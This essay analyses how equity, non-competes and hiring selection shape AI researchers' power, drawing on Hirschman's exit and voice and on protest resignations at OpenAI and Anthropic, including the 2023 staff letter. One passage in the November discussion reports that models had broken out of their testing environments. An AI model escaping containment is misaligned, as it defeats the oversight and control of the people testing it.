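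The agreements are the clearest evidence that a frontier lab used equity to discourage criticism. They could do this without OpenAI cancelling anyone's units, as long as people believed it might. But the reversal is also an example of successful voice, although the concession was an easy one. OpenAI said it had never used the power, the publicity was making the clause a liability, and the company didn't have to change its models or plans.

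### Higher pay and non-competes at DeepMind

DeepMind's founders were in a stronger position than most employees when they tried to break away from Google in 2017. They had sold the company on the condition that armed forces would never use its technology and that an ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Google responded with higher salaries and stock awards, and the founders stayed, according to the *New York Times* report that Lovely quotes.

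If the founders' complaint was about control, Google responded by raising their pay. The raise also made another attempt to leave more expensive, because new stock awards give people more to forfeit. But the report doesn't establish that they stayed for the money. They had already turned down twice as much from Facebook, partly over the ethics board. Google also owned the company, so they could not simply take it with them.

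DeepMind can also rely on British non-compete law. In April 2025, TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* described clauses that kept some staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months after they left. Some senior researchers faced a year of "garden leave", during which the company pays them not to work. Google defended the clauses as standard, while critics said they stifled talent and might drive researchers abroad.

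A year off can be a penalty even when it is paid. Labs release new models every few months, so a researcher who sits out a year returns with dated knowledge, and a rival that needs someone now may hire another person. Clauses that require a year off before joining a competitor therefore make it harder to use a rival's offer as a threat, though researchers can still resign in protest and give interviews.

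Researchers have been leaving DeepMind anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in the second quarter of 2023 the company hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, a ratio that fell to about two by the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people through public information. They cover DeepMind worldwide, so they can't show how many British researchers stayed because of a non-compete.

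Staff told Nolan that one reason people left DeepMind was the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Equity at one lab can thus draw people away from another, which counts against the claim that shares tie researchers to their employer. It fits better with the broader claim that shares tie researchers to the interests of the AI industry. A researcher who exchanges Google stock for Anthropic stock still gets richer if investors remain enthusiastic about AI, and still has a reason to dislike anything that would slow down the whole industry.

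### People who agreed before they arrived

Even researchers who own no shares might want much the same things as their managers, because they chose to work there. People who think nobody should build frontier AI mostly don't apply to frontier labs. Recruiters may also prefer candidates who believe in the company's plans. Researchers who change their minds tend to leave, and their replacements have gone through the same selection.

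People who joined DeepMind before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google, a former engineer told Nolan. The lab had also tightened its rules on publishing research. As researchers who dislike the new direction leave and others join knowing about it, opposition should fade even if pay and contracts stay the same.

Researchers can agree with a lab's plans without being confident that they are safe. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. On this account, staff may share the critics' fears but keep building because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise win. Selling their shares would not change that belief. However, Coxon had spent only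 four months at Anthropic and was explaining his decision to leave.

According to Curi, several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Neither their choice of employer nor their shares kept them quiet, although endorsing a general warning about AI is less risky for an employee than opposing a particular launch.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement inside labs comes from selection. One way to do so would be to survey researchers before they receive an offer and again after their shares have grown in value. Unchanged views would point to selection, while a shift towards the company's position would suggest that the shares or the workplace had influenced them.

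### When leaving is expensive but possible

In his 1970 book, Hirschman explains why an organisation benefits when its members find it hard to leave. Members who would give up too much by leaving lose the threat of exit, one of their strongest sources of leverage. If the penalty for leaving is severe, they may not even mention leaving, for fear that the organisation will punish the threat too. An employee might well hesitate to hint at a rival's offer just before the next round of share grants.

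The book also suggests that people who gave up a lot to join an organisation, or who would lose a lot by leaving, have a stake in believing it is doing well. Hirschman expected them to be slower to notice a decline but then to fight harder to reverse it. If so, silence among well-paid researchers could end rather suddenly.

Schoppa argues, in reply to Clark and colleagues, that when leaving is hard, people also have a reason to organise. Leaders can usually ignore one person's complaint but not complaints from nearly everyone, so each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A sudden shock can change those expectations. Schoppa borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator considers making water five times as expensive. People can't stop drinking water or find a cheaper supply on their own, so their only option is to protest. They will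 find it easier to organise if they already know and trust each other, and such ties tend to form where people stay for a long time.

Even a small protest can be useful because it shows leaders that they've gone too far. Schoppa therefore expects people to have the least influence when leaving is moderately hard, and to regain influence as they run out of alternatives. Schoppa based this prediction on theory and called for experiments and observational studies to test it.

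Researchers with large share grants probably fall near the low point. In the example, leaving costs the researcher $3.5 million, enough to make most people hesitate. But that is far less serious than losing access to water, since the researcher keeps $5 million in shares and can start another well-paid job. Someone in that position can't easily threaten to leave and isn't desperate enough to organise. Frequent moves between labs also give colleagues less time to build the ties that Schoppa's argument relies on.

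Leaving costs less for the most sought-after researchers, because a rival will cover their losses, and for new recruits, whose grants haven't had time to grow. The tie would therefore be strongest for capable people a year or two into a grant that has risen a lot in value. Their position can change quickly, for example when a lock-up ends or the share price falls.

Researchers' reasons to organise also depend on what the dispute is about. A researcher who dislikes a manager can escape by changing jobs. Hirschman used the term "public evil" for a harm that people can't escape by leaving the organisation that produces it, and an AI catastrophe would be one. A researcher who fears such a catastrophe may be able to afford to resign without escaping the danger, so by Schoppa's reasoning they would have more cause to organise than we would expect from their pay.

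Non-competes make exit harder in Britain than in California, and DeepMind's British staff were the first at a frontier lab to vote for a union, as Schoppa's curve would predict. But staff told reporters they were objecting to military uses of their work, which would have been a reason to organise even if they had been free to join a rival immediately.

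## The case for staying inside and the case for resigning in protest

DeepMind's British staff could vote for a union only because enough unhappy people had stayed. On a third view of scarce talent, researchers' total power matters less than which of them leave and whether they do so quietly. Hirschman's 1970 book contains most of the arguments for staying and for resigning, and the public resignations since 2024 provide some evidence.

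### The people who care most leave first

When a shop raises its prices, it loses the customers who value its goods least. Hirschman noticed that when quality falls instead, the most demanding customers leave first because the decline bothers them most, although they would have been the best at complaining. A lab that froze salaries would mainly lose people who care about money, but cutting safety testing would mainly drive out the people who care about testing, who are also best able to explain what is wrong with the cut.

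Suppose a company tests each new model for ten weeks, and the five members of its safety team think the tests need at least nine, eight, seven, six and five weeks. Managers will back down if three people object at once. The managers cut testing to eight and a half weeks, and the most demanding member objects and resigns. They later cut it to seven and a half weeks and then to six and a half, and one more person objects and resigns each time. The managers never face more than one objector at a time. If the first two had stayed and kept objecting, the third cut would have met three objections and failed.

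OpenAI may have lost people in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025). Kokotajlo was a critic who had himself left, and his estimate doesn't show whether worried staff were leaving faster than everyone else at a company with high turnover.

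Some managements are glad to see their critics leave. Hirschman thought that a lazy monopolist could be more comfortable with a small competitor than without one, because the competitor takes the customers who complain most. He observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and called the region's generous right of asylum almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Rival AI labs could have a similar effect. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI to do similar work, so OpenAI no longer had to argue with him about its priorities. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI wanted him to leave.

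### When leaving does not escape the harm

Resigning does not protect a researcher from a public evil such as an AI catastrophe. Similarly, parents who move their child from a bad public school to a private one still live in a town where most people went to the public school.

Hirschman concluded that a member who faces a public evil should consider what the organisation will do after they leave. Suppose that if a researcher leaves and someone else replaces them, the chance of a catastrophe rises by *d*. If *H* is the size of the harm, staying prevents an expected harm of *d* × *H*. When *H* is enormous, even a tiny *d* seems to justify staying. The worse the organisation gets, the more harm there is to prevent, and the harder it becomes to justify leaving.

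Nobody can observe *d*, so each researcher has to estimate it while drawing a salary that depends on the answer. It may even be negative, because a respected safety researcher may reassure customers and regulators who ought to be worried, and someone who designs training runs helps more dangerous models arrive sooner.

Hirschman distrusted this reasoning too, and thought people usually used it to excuse opportunism. He grudgingly made an exception for organisations that can do harm on the largest scale, meaning powerful states. Having some sensible people still inside when a crisis comes may help, even if they have been spineless until then, provided their spinelessness "turns into spine (voice) at the decisive moment".

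That condition is hard to meet, because the decisive moment may not be obvious. A lab makes hundreds of small decisions about which tests to run, what results to accept and when to begin the next training run. Someone who is saving their influence for the most important decision can keep putting off using it, always believing that decision is still to come.

Hirschman also argued that nobody can escape a public evil by leaving, so the real choice between exit and voice is whether to object from inside or to resign and object from outside. By that reasoning, a silent resignation is hard to defend unless the person's own work was making things worse.

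### The domestication of dissenters

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, argued in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (The Atlantic, 1968) that American officials who doubted the Vietnam War had so little effect on it partly because of the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the government's own devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for the right side, and the others felt good because they had given it a hearing. The war continued to escalate. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with an affectionate "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

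Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet about one decision to have influence over later ones, then had the same reason to keep quiet when those came. He acknowledged that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had left earlier.

Hirschman took up the argument and added that once everyone knows what the official doubter will say, they can discount it in advance. He also argued that a doubter who agrees to behave as a member of the team gives up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

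Safety staff are vulnerable to this because raising concerns is their job. If managers expect the safety team to ask for more time before every launch, the request may have no more influence than Ball's speeches did, yet the company can truthfully say it consulted its experts. The team would be in a much stronger position if company rules let it block a launch, a power Ball never had. A useful test of the team's influence is whether its objections ever make the company give something up, such as an earlier release date or chips meant for another project.

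### What people say about staying and leaving

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he once wondered whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that its risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This argument from influence also supports staying, but it applies better to a chief executive, who decides how a company trains and releases its models, than to a researcher whose manager can overrule them.

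People inside also have better information, because they see models before the public does and hear what their colleagues say in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which an outsider couldn't have known. Someone who resigns can still describe what they saw, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

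Companies, like individual researchers, fear that someone worse would take their place. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). If every lab believes it is the most responsible, all but one must be wrong, and their staff may be staying for a reason that isn't true. Some who stay are uneasy. One Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker that he often wondered if "maybe we should just stop", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

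Researchers who resign talk about complicity. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Coxon, who left the company later that year, asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. He was challenging the replacement argument, since researchers who expect the work to continue without them can use that to excuse almost anything.

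The other common reason for leaving is the freedom to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what former employees could say. By 2026, researchers had less need to resign to give a general warning. Curi describes the labs' social media policies as "largely freewheeling", and Marks discussed human extinction in public while keeping his job. But confidentiality rules cover the details of particular models both before and after a resignation, so leaving doesn't make it much safer to reveal them.

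### Public resignations from 2024 to early 2026

Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.

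Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". OpenAI then dissolved Leike's team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later that month the board created a safety and security committee, which at first included Altman. The committee made a real change to how the company oversaw its models, but it isn't clear that Leike's resignation caused it, and it did not give his former team the computing power he had wanted. Like Ball in Thomson's description, Leike by his own account had a senior post and permission to disagree but didn't prevail. That is only his side, though, and a manager can lose a dispute over resources without having been ignored.

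Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI in late 2024, after four years working on safety. He called the race to build artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble" and said no lab knew how to keep such a system aligned with human goals. He described the competition as "a really bad equilibrium", in which a lab that wanted to be careful would have to hurry because others could cut corners.

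Adler's complaint was about the whole industry, so OpenAI could have conceded little to him alone. Nolan reports no reply from the company. On the day of Adler's announcement, Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by promising to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. He was not responding to Adler, but the timing illustrates Adler's point well.

Sharma was one of several people who left in one week of February 2026. He resigned from Anthropic with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, doubted that the letter had much to do with the AI industry. It is hard to see what Anthropic could have done to satisfy Sharma, and the company is not known to have changed its practices in response. By choosing to become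 invisible, he also gave up most of the influence he could have had as an outside critic.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, had a much more specific objection to the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it on an unprecedented scale. She announced her resignation in a New York Times article. OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig feared that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her resignation did not stop the rollout. Giving way would have cost OpenAI a new source of revenue, and her only leverage was her own work, which she had already withdrawn.

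Two of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week with friendly farewells, while Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Their departures count as exits but are poor evidence of protest. At the same time, OpenAI closed its seven-person mission alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist. A company can therefore lose a group that might have objected without anyone resigning.

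### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Unlike most people who had resigned in protest before him, he was leaving a job that directly involved making models more capable. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

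He said that staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them but felt obliged to develop such systems first. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "cut corners".

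Within a day, people still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks and another safety researcher, Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two safety employees said they also thought the labs should slow down, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026).

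Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. On 13 September, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

The day before, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He also conceded little on who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the criticism of the race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, given that Amodei's company was winning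 and preparing to list its shares.

Anthropic took more concrete steps in November. Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Unlike its September statements, these steps slowed the company's own work. But it is impossible to say how much Coxon contributed. Amodei's first essay cited the speed of recent progress, and by then both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that models had broken out of their testing environments. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, which he had begun drafting before Coxon resigned.

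### Does Coxon's case show that exit strengthens voice?

Coxon's departure from Anthropic prompted colleagues to speak out, which shows that exit does not always reduce voice among those who stay. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings from people working at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Hirschman had already revised his theory to allow for this. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he argued that the flight of so many East Germans in 1989 alarmed loyal citizens who had no wish to leave and finally led some of them to protest. Demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We are staying here". Hubinger and Marks were in a somewhat similar position, since they spoke up about the danger while remaining committed to their employer.

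Coxon's resignation is also a weak test of the original claim, which concerns losing the members who do most of the objecting. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and the company still had Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who had more standing there and knew its safety work better. If they resigned over the following year and nobody replaced them as critics, that would be much stronger evidence that exit weakens voice.

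Staff were becoming more outspoken before Coxon left. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in July about slowing development, and Pachocki had argued for a slower pace two days before Coxon's posts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the response a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion until they see enough others express it, and then many speak at once. On that explanation, Coxon made it easier for his colleagues to admit what they already thought, rather than persuading them of anything.

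The size of Coxon's audience is a poor guide to the strength of his case. His first post had 169 million views by 13 September, against about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's, although all three gave rather similar warnings. Lichtenberg suggests that growing public opposition to data centres had prepared people to listen, and that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected Coxon's forecast but valued his evidence about what people at the two companies were thinking. That distinction seems right, because Coxon's three years at the labs gave him good knowledge of his colleagues' fears but did not show that those fears were correct.

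His colleagues' support was also a limited kind of voice. They agreed with a description of the danger, but they did not publicly ask Anthropic to cancel a training run or say they would leave if it refused. Amodei could agree with them without giving anything up, and his friendliness towards Coxon resembles Johnson's towards Moyers. The delay in November counts against a purely cynical reading, unless the company would have delayed anyway.

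A researcher can resign from a company in protest only once. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic had lost his work whether or not it changed course, so he had nothing left to withhold. He could keep the subject in the news, but only the people who had stayed could still threaten to leave.

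## What the November 2023 letter at OpenAI shows about staff power

Nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave in November 2023, after the board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. No other group of AI workers is known to have defeated their company's leadership so quickly. But the staff were fighting to restore a chief executive, the company's largest investor had offered them all jobs, and many of them were about to sell shares.

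Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but its verdict doesn't establish why staff signed the letter or why the board gave way. Witnesses testified under oath and could be challenged by lawyers, which makes their testimony better evidence than most 2023 reporting. But none of the main witnesses was neutral. Microsoft was a defendant, Helen Toner had voted for the dismissal, and Ilya Sutskever still held OpenAI shares worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). GeekWire, whose reporters read more than 200 court documents, cautions that Musk's side picked the latest exhibits to support its case.

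### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the founders had designed the organisation to resist pressure from investors.

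On Friday 17 November four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. The four were McCauley, Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit the company hours later. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, only the night before that she would be interim chief executive. Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

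By that night Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary for Altman's team, ready to file on Monday morning.

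The directors were looking for alternatives too, and discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Toner testified that this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever said he didn't know what they were.

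On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

In the letter, which appeared on Monday, the signatories told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's subsidiary, which they said had positions for everyone. They were firmer in the next sentence, promising to leave "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. They also wanted Altman back. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who was a director and was therefore demanding his own resignation.

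Microsoft declined to comment on the letter that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), so at first the main public evidence that it would hire every OpenAI employee was the employees' own word. The board didn't give in at once. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) described a message in which an OpenAI executive asked staff to be patient while talks continued.

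On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a board of three. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an investigation into his dismissal. The staff had won their main demand, Altman's return, but not their demand that the whole board resign.

Reported signature counts range from 500 to 730, mainly because the list was still growing when journalists counted it. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, published late on Monday morning, New York time, reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of about 700. Zahn reported nearly 600. The Decoder (2023) first reported about 650 out of 770, and later raised the number to 730. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported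 at least 725 out of roughly 770 on Tuesday. Shontell's staff figure of 700 was probably a rounder estimate. On the highest count, 95 per cent of the staff signed and about 40 people did not.

### Why Microsoft's offer mattered so much

Staff began threatening to leave before they had anywhere to go together. Nadella testified that he offered them jobs at Microsoft because many were planning to quit OpenAI, which he thought would be very bad for both companies. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he didn't want them to start a new company or join others that were recruiting them. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

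Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave much more believable, as the model of credible exit would predict. Toner testified that the company's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse". A researcher who resigned alone on Friday would have forfeited unvested shares and perhaps ended up at a different company from most of their colleagues. By Monday, the same researcher could expect to do similar work with the same people under the same boss.

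Microsoft also meant to make up for the shares employees would lose by leaving OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion, which may be a maximum rather than an estimate. Divided equally among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though actual amounts would have varied enormously. At the time, the newsletter SemiAnalysis expected packages of $10 million or more for people who had been at OpenAI for several years.

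Toner also said, in Luciano-Adams's report, that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. This is probably the most important statement in the testimony, because the directors were not trying to protect a share price. According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. A threat by staff to leave has less force against a director who thinks that way.

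If OpenAI's researchers had scattered among several employers, some of their work might have stopped or slowed. Microsoft's offer meant they could all continue it together at a company that owed its duty to shareholders, where the nonprofit's directors would have no say. A director who worried about how OpenAI developed AI could reasonably prefer an OpenAI with Altman and a new board. Toner doesn't give this reasoning in her quoted remarks, but it would explain why the offer affected the board's view of its mission as well as of the company's prospects.

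The failure of merger talks with Anthropic weakened the board's position. Anthropic had experienced leaders and researchers who could have kept OpenAI running after a mass departure. Without them, such a departure would have left the directors with valuable models and hardly anyone able to improve them.

Several rich buyers wanted OpenAI's team, so the staff's power did not come from Microsoft alone. Microsoft was the fastest and best prepared of these buyers. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly invited OpenAI's researchers to apply to him by email, according to Fortune (2023). The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had been prepared to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman, according to Shontell. The competition to hire the staff is good evidence that they were scarce.

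Altman also mattered to the threat, because hundreds of people who want to leave together need to agree on a destination, and they could simply agree to follow him. In the same answer, Toner said that Microsoft's involvement gave "Sam significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement". That leverage was Altman's, but it rested on the staff's readiness to follow him. The staff might have had much less leverage if they had wanted something Altman opposed.

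### Nadella's denial

Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, according to Atkins. That is plausible, because he didn't need to make the demand himself. On the Monday he said publicly that he wouldn't oppose Altman's return and that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. In his deposition he called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than seeing them go to a competitor.

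Microsoft was more active in choosing the new board. Text messages released in the lawsuit show Altman asking Nadella about candidates, and Nadella and Scott rejecting some of them. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments.

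Both men were defending arrangements that Musk was attacking in court, so they had reason to play down Microsoft's influence. Toner had some reason to overstate it, since losing to a company worth trillions of dollars is less embarrassing than losing to one's own employees. But Toner and Nadella agree that staff first threatened to leave, Microsoft responded by offering them jobs, and the board then faced a more serious threat.

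The directors were under other pressure too. Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Shontell thought D'Angelo was probably hearing from many of his Silicon Valley peers. Three days after the reinstatement, another article in Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the affair, with Nadella forcing the board to act. Toner's testimony supports that conclusion, but nobody can say whether the letter would have worked without pressure from lawyers and angry investors.

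### The shares that staff were about to sell

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. The buyers were Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and possibly others. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

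For an employee who planned to sell $2 million of shares, Altman's return was clearly the best of three outcomes, and the letter was the obvious way to get it. If he came back, the cash would probably arrive within weeks. At Microsoft, the employee would have to rely on a promise of compensation whose terms nobody had published. If the employee stayed at OpenAI while most colleagues left, the shares might be worth very little.

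Money alone doesn't explain why almost everyone signed. Someone hired that autumn would have had few or no vested shares to sell in December, although they did have an interest in the value of their unvested shares. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His statement is hard to weigh, because a person with a very large stake has good reason to say this whether or not it is true.

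People with a lot of money at risk may have helped start the letter. Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, organised it, according to a summary in Particle's *OpenAI Trial*. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft is not a venture capital firm and employees may have asked an investor for help with the wording.

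### Trust in Altman and a board that did not explain itself

Many employees were fond of Altman. On the Monday several of them, including Murati, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and he answered many of the posts with heart emojis. Altman and Brockman may also have campaigned for support. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard second-hand that the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

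The directors made it easy for that version to spread. The signatories complained that they had received no clear explanation for the dismissal. Nadella couldn't get a clear answer from the board either, and he told the court that "jealousy" or a misunderstanding might have been behind the dismissal. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said their handling of it had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS.

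Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour by Altman "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He compiled it into a 52-page document at the other directors' request. But the directors had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to respond, and Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

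Murati could have changed what the staff believed. According to CTech, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his document came from her, and the two had discussed removing Altman. She then signed the letter that condemned the board for removing him. In a deposition quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said she thought Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said that Murati was not interested in explaining her own part to her team.

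The letter is weak evidence that staff had weighed the board's concerns and rejected them, because most of them didn't know what the concerns were. If they had known on Friday that two of their most senior colleagues had supplied the case against Altman, some might have hesitated. They might still have signed, because an employee can believe that a chief executive lies and still prefer his return to the company's collapse.

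### Pressure from colleagues

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, didn't sign the letter and said that people had felt pressure to do so. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but complained that the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace them. The published text did ask for two "lead independent directors", so he may have meant that two were not enough or that they would not be independent of Altman.

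Mowshowitz argues that a large share of the people who refused to sign the letter had left OpenAI within six months. He thinks this might reflect retaliation, in which case many others probably signed out of fear. He also accepts a milder explanation, that people who disliked the company's direction chose to leave because they felt unwelcome or thought their work was doing harm. Only about 40 people refused to sign, so a few departures would change the proportion a good deal, and nobody has published a full list of who left and why.

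Signing carried little risk once the list was long, whatever the signatory thought of Altman.

| What happens next | An employee who signed | An employee who did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | Is one of 700 supporters | Is one of a few dozen people who didn't support the boss |
| Most of the staff move to Microsoft | Has a job with the team | May also get a job there, but has opposed the move |
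| The board holds out and most people stay | Is one of 700 people, too many for the board to punish | Has pleased a board that few colleagues respect |

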